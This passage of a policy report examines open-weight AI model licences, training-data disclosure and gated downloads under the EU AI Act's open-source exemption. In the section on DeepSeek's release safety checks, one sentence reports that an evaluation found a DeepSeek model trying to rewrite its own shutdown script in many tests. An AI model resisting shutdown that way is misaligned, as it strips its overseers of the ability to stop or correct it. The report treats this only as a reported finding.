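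Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it because the model would run outside Meta's own services. This training matters more for preventing misuse. Meta also tested the model for the most severe risks and found that it met its thresholds for release. Neither step affects whether the model qualifies for the exemption.

### Other companies' licences

Stability AI, best known for its image generators, limits free use by revenue. According to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, organisations with annual revenue below $1 million can use and distribute Stability AI's core models for free, while larger ones may have to buy a licence. Research-only use is free at any revenue, so a university can study the models without asking, but commercial research, such as auditing AI for a fee, requires registration. The revenue limit fails the Commission's test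 because it can make commercial users pay.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence, with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The guidelines allow licences to require credit, and large companies don't need Moonshot's permission as they would need Meta's above its user threshold, so the licence would probably qualify.

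Google dropped its restrictions with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses, and Google reserved the right to restrict use that it believed broke the terms.

| Model and year of licence | Who needs a separate licence | Limits on use | Would the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (2025) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Long list of banned uses; no multimodal rights for EU-based parties | No |
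| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | Companies with over 100 million monthly users at release | List of banned uses; no use in the EU | No |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Hosting companies with over $20 million in revenue | No military or critical-infrastructure use | No |
| Stability AI's core models | Organisations with over $1 million in annual revenue, in many cases | Acceptable-use policy | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Nobody | None, but large products must show its name | Probably |
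| Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 (2026) | Nobody | None | Yes |

Most of the failures in the table come from clauses about money, competitors or territory. Treating safety clauses more strictly or more loosely would change none of the answers, so the conflict between paragraphs 80 and 84 matters less for these models than it might seem.

### The charge of open-washing

Critics accuse Meta and others of open-washing by calling restricted releases open source. The name already had commercial benefits, and the AI Act added a legal one. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that a few very large companies claimed to be open source while using their licences to hold back competition. In their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), which appears on the Open Source Initiative's website, they also argued that when developers withhold code and information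 about training data, small companies that build on the models can't assess the risks of bias or of breaking privacy and copyright law. They asked the Commission to make clear that such models don't count as open source under the Act.

The letter gets some details wrong. It says Meta prohibits using Llama to train other AI, but Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, subject to the naming rule. It also says anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate a special licence, but the threshold counts users before the release. The letter's main complaint about the licence is still right, and the Commission's guidelines ruled out user thresholds three months later.

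The guidelines did not adopt the complaint about data. Meta does disclose some of its data sources. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies, quotes Meta in its *Meta Transparency Report* as using public and licensed data and material from its own products, including public Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant. A small company can't learn much about its copyright risk from that description. The training-data summary should give it more information, and Meta would have to provide one even if it qualified for the exemption.

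It is harder to show that companies use the label because of the exemption. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, finds it credible that the AI Act is part of Meta's motive, since the Act treats open-source models differently without requiring them to meet the Initiative's definition. But Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. Willison also reports a reader's point that Meta had stretched the term in 2017, with a custom licence for its React software.

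The savings would be small for Meta, too. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the proprietary Muse Spark, names an Irish subsidiary as the provider, so Meta doesn't need to appoint an EU representative for that model. Because Muse Spark is closed, Meta also has to write the full documentation for it, and could reuse much of this for Muse Spark Open, which is based on a later version. A smaller company outside the EU, with no closed model to document, would gain more from a false claim.

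Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, list the open-source exemption among the ways that companies might obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They compare research and open-source exemptions to the one for scientific whaling, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives companies a motive to avoid it. That figure probably overstates what a company would save by using the exemption for models, which lifts only some paperwork. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act was too new for many cases of avoidance to have been documented, so they rely heavily on cases from other fields.

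Developers have legitimate commercial reasons for restricting their licences. When asked whether Llama is open source, Meta now says that it has a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. Limits on revenue or hosting let a company give its model to small developers while preventing large ones from selling access to a model they didn't pay to train. Without such limits, some companies might publish no weights at all. But a company that keeps the right to charge its largest users has a weaker claim to exemptions that legislators meant for models anyone can build on.

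Some public bodies also want restrictions on harmful uses. McDuff and colleagues note that a French government centre that advises on digital regulation prefers very open models whose licences do "not allow unethical usage". A developer who followed that advice but wrote the restrictions too broadly could lose the EU exemption.

### Whether anyone enforces the use restrictions

The safety case for these licences depends on someone noticing when a user breaks them. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded copy of Llama, or what the model answers, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. If a fraudster runs Llama on their own computer to write fake reviews, Meta has no direct way to find out. Even if Meta found out and withdrew the licence, the fraudster would still have the weights.

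McDuff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about such licences generally, describing tools for tracking whether users obey them as "severely lacking". Programs that scan software can detect that a product contains a licensed component, but they are much worse at detecting what people do with it. Hidden marks in a model's output might one day help trace it, but the paper reports that workable methods are lacking for now and that there is little infrastructure for spotting violations even when the source is known. A large company may be able to investigate some cases itself, but a university group usually can't. The researchers support these licences and built a free tool for writing them, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

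People used the same tool to write 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025. Each licence had ten compulsory clauses, and users could choose from 15 more. They often chose clauses on disinformation and seldom chose those on warfare or injury and death. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers find it harder to imagine physical harms from a model that writes text. That may be true of most small models, but it means the clauses they choose don't necessarily cover the worst things a model could help with.

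Universities are more likely than fraudsters to obey Llama's acceptable-use policy. Researchers whose work the policy prohibits can email Meta a detailed request, which it considers case by case. A researcher who wants Llama to write a thousand fake reviews in order to train a program to detect them might have to send such a request. Meta may well agree, but the research would still depend on the developer's approval.

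McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't track violations may instead try to make a model perform badly in certain domains. This would limit what a criminal could do with the model, at least until someone trained the ability back in, but it would also limit researchers and other legitimate users.

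## DeepSeek and other downloadable models released without training data

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, puts far fewer conditions on its models than Meta put on Llama. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and sell the result without asking. But DeepSeek keeps its training data secret, and the AI Act's exemption doesn't require the company to release it.

### What DeepSeek publishes

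DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Each model uses only a small part of its weights for any one token, so running it takes less computation than its size suggests. The newest of several updates, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out in October, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists it among that month's open releases.

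In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek says it releases the weights and inference code of all its models under the MIT licence and publishes a technical report on each model. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. It has no threshold for user numbers, no list of banned uses and no clause about where users live.

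Outsiders disagree about whether DeepSeek publishes its code. The AI Agent Index, a database on MIT's website, lists the code of the earlier V3 model as available, while the Open Source Initiative's *Open Data Initiative* says DeepSeek did not share its code openly. They probably refer to different code. DeepSeek releases what people need to run a model, but not the code it used to prepare the data and train the model.

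DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough engineering detail for a rival laboratory to learn a lot from it. It states the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes. It also describes two techniques that kept training stable, although DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why they work.

DeepSeek describes how it built its training data in a two-paragraph section. The data came to more than 32 trillion tokens and included mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. DeepSeek started from V3's data, added more languages and gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports. It also filtered out mass-produced web text, because training on too much machine-written material can degrade a model. DeepSeek doesn't name any website, dataset or supplier in the section, or give the share of each kind of text.

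DeepSeek has published a little more about its data elsewhere. As Beijing was tightening its oversight of AI, the company disclosed that its data comes mainly from public online information and authorised third parties, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek says it filters out material that may infringe someone's rights and removes personal information as far as it can, but admits that some may remain. It may also use a small amount of what users type, after removing identifying details, to teach its models to answer questions, though users can opt out.

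Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which predates V4, gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used, who licensed data to it or what its web crawler is called. Someone had asked on DeepSeek's GitHub page for the crawler's name and got no answer. The report did give DeepSeek credit for explaining how and why it filters its data.

Stanford CRFM also quotes DeepSeek as saying that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. That may well be true, since such text is common on the web, but nobody outside the company can check without the data.

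### Whether DeepSeek qualifies for the exemption

The MIT licence grants all four rights that the European Commission requires. The weights are public and free, and the technical report describes the architecture in detail. If DeepSeek also explains the models' uses and limits well enough, V4-Flash should qualify for the exemption. Whether V4-Pro qualifies is less certain, but only because its training compute is close to the threshold for systemic risk.

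DeepSeek V4 still isn't open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. One of the Initiative's analysts confirmed that DeepSeek's models didn't meet the definition, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called them "at best 'open weights'". Both judgements came before V4, but DeepSeek hasn't released the missing training data since.

Neither DeepSeek nor Meta publishes the training data of its largest downloadable model. Meta must still document the origin and filtering of Muse Spark Open's data for the AI Office, because its hosting clause rules out the exemption. If DeepSeek qualifies for the exemption, it doesn't have to do the same. Whether European officials can get an account of the training data therefore depends on a hosting clause, even though that clause doesn't concern data.

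DeepSeek must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. It has until August 2027 to comply for its older models, including V3 and the reasoning model R1, but not for V4. DeepSeek's account of its training methods and the data section of the V4 report mention neither a copyright policy nor a summary on the Commission's template. The company may keep them elsewhere, such as in the Transparency Center on its website, and the Act doesn't require it to make the policy public. But the data descriptions in those two documents would not be enough for a summary, because they don't identify any sources.

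### DeepSeek's safety checks before release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release a model's weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese policy on frontier risks written specifically for open weights. A model that DeepSeek has approved for its own website will now need separate approval before the public can download it.

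DeepSeek will look at four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the model. For each, it will compare the new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones.

- If the new model is weaker than the strongest downloadable one, DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedures.
- If it equals or beats that model but falls short of the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
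- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in even one area, DeepSeek can release it only after showing a safety margin below critical thresholds, again with the committee's approval.

This is much closer to a test of misuse risk than anything in the AI Act's exemption. If people can already download a more capable model, releasing a weaker one probably adds little danger. DeepSeek will also test every model without the filters that run on its own servers, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them.

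The policy has weaknesses, though. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the most capable models. Whenever any company releases a stronger model, DeepSeek can also more easily classify its next one as ordinary by comparison.

China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed requiring developers of frontier models to get approval before sharing them abroad. Brand and Lambert report that open-source technologies would receive this approval automatically, so China too may soon have to decide whether a model released without its training data counts as open source.

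### How common secret training data is

DeepSeek's approach matters partly because so many people use Chinese models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. DeepSeek has fewer downloads, but it led the open models on OpenRouter, a service through which people pay to use models on other companies' computers.

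The broadest evidence on whether training data is available comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), in which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues used Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The site doesn't reliably record some facts, including whether the training data is available, so they paid people to check the 200 most downloaded models of each week by hand. This covered 2,875 models, which account for about half of all downloads.

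| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, so popular models count for more. In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed data had more downloads than models with available data. Longpre and colleagues describe this as open-weight models overtaking truly open-source ones. "Truly open-source" is somewhat too broad a label for models with available data, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training code.

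The decline is too large for small errors in the labels to matter. It may reflect a change in which models people download, rather than greater secrecy among individual developers. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of text encoders such as Google's BERT, which are small models for searching and sorting text. Since then people have turned to models that generate text and images, whose developers tend to disclose less. Many of the downloads are also of models outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, since half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with about 400 million weights or fewer. The records stop in the month when those rules began to apply, so they can't show whether the rules had any effect.

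In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined fewer models in more depth. They applied 24 yes-or-no criteria from Stanford's transparency index to 41 releases from 17 model families. The criteria all concern the main stage of training, including where the data came from, how the developer processed it and how much compute the training took. An AI model scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents.

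The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 criteria, and none met more than 10. The 14 that came with training code and substantial access to data averaged 16.1, and each met at least 14. Islam and Zaman point out that some of this gap is built in, because releasing code and data puts a model in the second group and also earns it points.

Developers stated the amount of training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but adequately explained how they acquired it for only five. Only one developer properly identified its main public datasets. None disclosed the mix of subjects in the data or released the training code.

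DeepSeek's scores have fallen as its models have improved. Its first three releases each met six criteria, V3 met five, V3.2 met four and V4-Flash met three. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and gave the proportion of training text from each, which it did not do for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Across all the families, scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between consecutive releases and rose in six.

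DeepSeek's score may have fallen partly because of how it writes its reports. The company says in *DeepSeek-V4* that it largely kept V3's methods for preparing data, but Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only if the developer clearly stated that it still applied. They warn that a lower score doesn't prove a developer deliberately withheld anything. They also chose mostly models with proper technical reports, so developers in general may disclose even less.

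### What developers write about the AI Act

Open-weight developers could still explain on a model's page how they comply with EU law, but very few do. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected the public pages of over three million models on Hugging Face in September 2026, just after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers. About two million had a model card, the page where developers describe a model. Only 1,012 of those cards, about one in 2,000, mentioned the AI Act.

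Of those, 94% contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some developers said that their model complied, and others said that European users were responsible for compliance. Developers rarely explained what they had done to comply. A few cards claimed that the Act didn't apply. One developer argued that its model had used too little compute to be general-purpose, treating the Commission's rule of thumb as part of the law.

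Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers keep quiet because they are relying on the open-source exemption. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence, and the exemption wouldn't excuse anyone from publishing a training-data summary. They also cite earlier research that found only 38% of models on the site declared a licence in a form software can read, and a model without a suitable licence can't qualify for the exemption.

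The researchers conclude that the gap between published models and documented compliance requires immediate action, and they want Hugging Face to add automatic checks. That seems too strong, since most of the three million models are probably too small, narrow or lightly altered for their developers to have provider duties. The researchers also searched only for mentions of the Act by name, so they would have missed a company that put its summary on its own website. The study is better evidence that the Act has not yet changed how developers describe their models than that thousands of developers are breaking it.

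The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said in a discussion on the site that they had retired the models partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements. A researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment with either model may now have to hunt for a copy.

Users also alleged that someone had broken the Act in 15 of 41 relevant discussions, but one user had started ten of those 15, and others reported that user for spam in three. Outsiders can only point to what they can see, such as a missing licence. It is difficult for them to say anything about a model's training data without a list of sources.

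### Whether the training-data summary fills the gap

The Commission's template should produce much more information than DeepSeek has disclosed in its documents on training. A provider must name its crawlers and say how they handle websites' instructions. It must list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content taken, although small companies can list fewer. It must also list the large public datasets it used and say whether it used licensed data, users' conversations or text from other AI models.

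If DeepSeek completed this template for V4, it would answer several of the questions on which Stanford CRFM gave it no credit. But the owner of a small website might still not know whether DeepSeek had used it, because the site could easily fall outside the top 10%. Companies that licensed data to DeepSeek could also remain anonymous, since the template covers whether a provider has such licences but not who granted them.

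Meta already has a summary for Muse Spark, a closed model, so a company can meet this duty without releasing its weights or data. It is harder to tell how many developers of open-weight models have produced one, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted mentions of the Act and didn't look for summaries.

The summary leaves out much of what matters for safety research. Suppose a model does well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It may have the knowledge, or it may have seen the test questions during training. To find out which, a researcher needs to search the training data or have the developer report how much it overlaps with the test. The template doesn't include this report, and none of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined fully met their criterion for it. That includes the releases with public data, though researchers can at least search that data themselves.

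Researchers also can't learn from the summary whether a developer removed dangerous material before training, beyond a general description of how it dealt with illegal content. That description may not cover instructions for growing a pathogen, since these may be legal to publish in a scientific journal. To study whether filtering out such papers makes a model safer, a researcher would need to know exactly what the developer filtered.

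The summary therefore gives rightsholders some of the information they lack, but gives safety researchers very little. This isn't really a failure of the template, since the Commission wrote it largely with copyright holders in mind. Open-source providers must still publish the summary, but it doesn't make up for the data they withhold.

### Why developers withhold their data

Copyright is probably the most important reason developers withhold training data. It limits what they may redistribute, and even a detailed list of sources could help a publisher sue. DeepSeek says it filters its data for potential infringement, but no filter will catch everything in 32 trillion tokens.

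In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) argues that the law has to trade off the interests of AI developers and data owners, since easier access to data helps developers but leaves owners with less direct benefit. Biga considers the EU's approach, which lets developers mine works unless the owner has opted out, a reasonable compromise. It works only if clear rules define a valid opt-out, preferably in a form that software can read. Developers would also have less to fear from naming their sources, since they could show that they had followed the rules.

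Rightsholders can't enforce an opt-out if they don't know who copied their work, and a publisher that wants to block DeepSeek's crawler in particular needs to know the crawler's name. Biga notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so owners would keep some protection even if copyright didn't restrict training at all. But that helps only owners who happen to see the model reproduce their work. Developers understandably want to avoid lawsuits, but that is a weak reason for the law to accept secrecy, especially if some of those lawsuits would be justified.

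Developers can also cite personal data as a reason to withhold training data. If DeepSeek published everything it collected, anyone could search it for a person's name, which might expose people who never knew that a crawler had copied their old forum posts. This is a good reason not to publish some of the raw text, but it doesn't justify withholding the names of large public datasets. Keeping the text secret doesn't fully protect people once the weights are public, either. Islam and Zaman cite research that recovered training text, including personal information, from a model's outputs.

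Competition is another reason to withhold training data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as their models become larger and more valuable. The choice and mixture of data can greatly affect a model's quality, and suppliers who license data are unlikely to let a customer give it away. DeepSeek published its training techniques in detail but said almost nothing about its data sources. This suggests that it considers the data either more valuable or legally riskier than the techniques, though it hasn't said which.

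Withholding training data probably does little to prevent misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs a working model, which DeepSeek already provides. A dataset could contain dangerous material that is hard to find elsewhere, but most text from the public web is available to anyone who searches for it.

All these reasons are also much weaker when the reader is a regulator. The AI Act requires technical documentation, but the exemption allows DeepSeek not to write it. This documentation would describe the data without containing it, and the authorities would have to keep it confidential, so it would not expose anyone's forum posts or give anything to a rival.

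## Gated downloads: models released only to registered or approved users

DeepSeek lets anyone with the link download its weights. Other developers require users to fill in a form first, and some review each request by hand. A licence may grant everyone the same rights even though the developer chooses who can download the model from its page.

### How gating works on Hugging Face

A model on Hugging Face has no gate unless its developer switches one on. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone who wants a gated model must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for other details, such as the user's company, country and intended use, and add boxes for users to tick.

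With automatic approval, everyone who shares this information gets the files immediately. With manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each request and may give a reason for a rejection in up to 200 characters. Rejected users cannot apply again. Under either setting, the developer can block a user at any time without notice.

Approval goes to individuals, so each researcher in a laboratory who wants to download the files needs separate approval. Organisations with a paid subscription can group their models so that a single approval gives a user access to all of them, including any added later, according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*.

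Hugging Face lets developers download a list of everyone who has asked for access, with names, email addresses and request times. Developers can also handle requests outside the site, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2, or approve only people who have paid. Another setting blocks users in the EU, whom Hugging Face identifies by their IP addresses.

### Which forms the Commission would accept

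The European Commission's guidelines allow "reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification processes", provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin (paragraph 79). Requiring personal data in exchange for access counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the security of the model and gains nothing financially (paragraph 87).

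Every gated model on Hugging Face requires an email address, which is usually personal data, so a provider who uses a gate there can keep the open-source exemption only if the security exception applies. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, lists "collecting user data as a condition of access" among the things the exemption does not allow.

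It isn't clear what "the security of the model" covers, but the most sensible reading is that a provider may collect the data it needs to keep a model from people who are likely to misuse it. Paragraph 79 refers to safety as well as security, and a provider can't verify users without collecting some data about them. A narrower reading, limited to protecting the model from theft or tampering, makes little sense when the provider gives the weights to anyone who asks. The broader reading would allow a real identity check, but probably not collecting email addresses that nobody reviews.

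| What users must do | Would the provider keep the exemption? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prove who they are, only to prevent misuse | Probably | Paragraph 79 allows fair verification |
| Give an email address, only for security warnings | Probably | The data serves security |
| Give an email address as a record that they accepted the terms | Probably not | The data serves another purpose |
| Name their company, so that sales staff can contact them | No | The provider gains commercially |
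| State their country, when the provider rejects some nationalities | Probably not | This is the guidelines' own example of discrimination |
| Connect from outside the EU | No | People in the EU cannot get the model |
| Promise not to use the model commercially | No | The promise restricts use |
| Pay before approval | No | The provider charges for access |

Hugging Face's documentation includes a sample form that asks for a company, a country, a date, an intended use and a promise of non-commercial use only. That promise alone would disqualify a provider who copied the form from the exemption. The documentation also shows the EU block on a model with an MIT licence. The licence would pass the Commission's test, but users in the EU still couldn't download the model.

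Manual approval also raises a problem under Article 53(2), which requires the provider to make the weights "publicly available". A check that anyone honest can pass is compatible with this requirement. But it is hard to call the weights public if the provider chooses users at its own discretion, even if it does not discriminate by country.

A provider could probably avoid these problems by posting a second copy that requires no form, since nobody would then have to give data to get the model.

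### Apertus 1.5, a language model behind a form

The Swiss AI Initiative, whose members include the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It is a fully open model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. By the usual estimate, training them took about 9 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^24 operations, so both are probably general-purpose models, and both are below the threshold for systemic risk. They can therefore qualify for the open-source exemption in principle.

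Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* has an Apache 2.0 licence, but before downloading the files, users must log in, share their email address and username, and agree to the licence and an acceptable-use policy. According to the technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the gated download records users' agreement to this policy.

Keeping a record of users' agreement isn't ordinarily a security measure. The policy for the first Apertus requires users to indemnify the two universities against legal claims arising from their use, which protects the universities rather than the model. The same policy appears on the page of an unofficial copy, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*. If Swiss AI uses the contact details mainly to keep such a record, it would not qualify for the exemption under a strict reading of paragraph 87.

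Strangely, DeepSeek, which doesn't name its data sources, would then have a better claim to the exemption than a project whose training data is all public. Regulators can't judge how open a model is from an email form, yet the form could determine whether they are entitled to documentation.

Swiss AI wouldn't lose much, however, because it has already published a training-data summary and a document on transparency and copyright. *Apertus 1.5* doesn't claim that these are legally sufficient. The main extra obligation might be appointing an EU representative, since Switzerland is outside the EU.

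The form also restricted access to the training-data summary in the model's repository. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation of that summary, found it in the gated repository, though Swiss AI had put a freely accessible copy on GitHub. Without that copy, a newspaper would have had to give its contact details to read something the Act requires providers to make public.

### Celer 2.6, and the difference between gated weights and an interface

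Some developers restrict downloads because they worry about misuse. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes three general language models with access rules that get stricter as capability and "potential misuse impact" increase. The version with 5 billion weights is open to download. Users can access the 10-billion version with a commercial or research licence, or through a managed interface. The 27-billion version requires licensed access or a place on a waiting list. In some cases, organisations can run the larger models themselves if they pass a review of their security and policies.

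The two larger models can't qualify for the exemption because their weights are not public. The smallest could, depending on its licence.

The safety benefit of these rules is probably small. A gate prevents misuse only if the model can do something that freely available models can't, and someone who can't get the 27-billion-weight version can download Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and no restrictions on use. The number of weights is only a rough guide to what a model can do, however. The developer also has other reasons for the restrictions, since the model card mentions support for business customers and whether the developer's infrastructure is ready.

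Celer's larger models are available both as gated weights and through an interface to the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists interface access separately from downloadable weights, and the two remain different even if users must fill in a form before downloading. The developer can monitor requests, repair safeguards and cut off users when they use the interface, but it can't do any of this once an approved user has downloaded the weights.

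Independent researchers usually learn more from gated weights than from a model available only through an interface. They can also keep the same version of the weights for years, whereas the developer may change or withdraw an interface-only model halfway through a study. The open-source exemption never applies to interface-only models, however generously the developer grants access.

### How much of the ecosystem is gated

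Gated models made up about 3.6% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up to August, according to Longpre and colleagues. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4%, and those that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%. Both shares were 0.0% for the period up to 2022. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as rising, but the share for models that only required accepting conditions was higher in 2024, at 3.3%.

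These figures cover only the popular models that people checked by hand. They also understate how many people use models that began behind a gate, because downloads of a copy are counted under that copy, and count as ungated if it has no form. Meta gates the Llama series, but a converted version of Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

### What a gate does about misuse

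Automatic approval does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can sign up with a throwaway email address. The developer gets a list of people who downloaded the model, but can't tell from it which of them used the model to write a phishing email. The list could still help the developer warn honest users about a serious fault.

Manual approval can stop some people from downloading a model from the developer's page, but anyone approved can upload the weights somewhere else. Someone reposted the first Apertus as *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, describing it as the "same model as original, but without privacy-violating gating mechanism". The original form was open to everyone, and the Apache licence allows redistribution.

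Later users of the copy may even be free of the acceptable-use policy. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one commenter argues that people who receive the model from someone else under Apache 2.0 need to follow only that licence, though whoever accepted the policy may still be bound by it. The restriction therefore lasts only while everyone who shares the model chooses to keep it. Some people keep the gate when they could drop it. For example, *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a text-only conversion of the newer model, has the same kind of form, with automatic approval.

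A provider can't claim the exemption and also require approved users to keep the weights within their group, because a ban on passing the weights on would disqualify its licence.

Even if users are banned from sharing the weights, a leak becomes much more likely as more users are approved. If each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 users and about 63% with 1,000.

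*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes verified access for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have a clear scientific benefit. Only researchers with suitable credentials could download them. The paper cautions against relying on licence terms, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes despite Meta's ban. Users could also break a rule against leaking the model, so the proposal depends on choosing trustworthy people and keeping their number small. Verified access makes sense for a model that is too dangerous for general release, but a model released this way isn't open in the AI Act's sense.

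A temporary gate is easier to defend than a permanent one because if a few dozen outsiders find a dangerous fault, the developer can still fix it or cancel the wider release. Hugging Face says developers commonly use gating this way, to share early research models before releasing them more widely.

### Delays and refusals for researchers

Manual approval mostly burdens researchers who follow the rules. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider rejecting a request for SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The user gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and wanted the model for non-commercial robotics research. The post doesn't include a reason for the rejection, so we can't assume that nationality was the cause. But because Hugging Face doesn't let rejected users apply again, the researcher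 had to ask in public.

Approval can also fail for administrative reasons. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao reports having permission from Meta's website to use Llama for academic research but still being unable to download it from Hugging Face. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent.

These individual complaints don't show how often Meta or anyone else turns researchers away, but access is a common topic. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of how people discuss language models on Hugging Face, counted 85 cases about permission to access a model, 61 about calling a model from code, and only seven about training data.

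Manual approval also lets a developer reject a critic who has published embarrassing findings, or block them before the next version comes out. Researchers who want to test a model's safeguards may be unwilling to tell its developer who they are and what they plan to do. Anyone who wants to repeat their experiment may need the same approval.

In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a forum user suggests that people whom Meta rejects could use another model. That is good advice for someone who just needs a working chatbot, but a researcher studying Llama can't substitute another model, and may end up with a copy that a stranger uploaded. Unless they can compare the files with the originals, they won't know whether a fault came from Meta or from the stranger.

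## OLMo and Apertus: what full release lets safety researchers do

Some developers publish nearly everything, including the training data. The best-known fully open language models are Apertus and OLMo, which comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Full release allows some kinds of safety research that aren't possible with weights alone, but it doesn't qualify developers for any extra exemptions under the AI Act.

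### What the two projects publish

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers released the mix of about 6 trillion tokens they trained the models on and the pool of 9 trillion tokens they drew it from, so outsiders can see what they left out as well as what they used. Groups with less hardware can work with a sample of 150 billion tokens.

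*Apertus 1.5*, from Swiss AI, points to a public list of every dataset, with its version and licence, but researchers must get third-party data from the original providers. This avoids some of the legal risk of republishing other people's work, but it also makes the data less permanent. Many of the image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who downloads the images in two years may not get the same ones.

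| Part | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 and 32 billion | 8 and 70 billion |
| Training data | Full mixes and the pools behind them | List of all datasets; own datasets and fine-tuning mix published |
| Checkpoints | From every stage of training | Major ones from pretraining, and one after each later stage |
| Code | Data processing, training and evaluation | Data processing, training and evaluation |
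| Documentation | Technical report and training logs | Technical report, statement of the model's intended values, EU training-data summary |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, with a form and an acceptable-use policy |
| Disclosure score | 17 out of 24 | 15 out of 24 for Apertus 1.0; no score for 1.5 |

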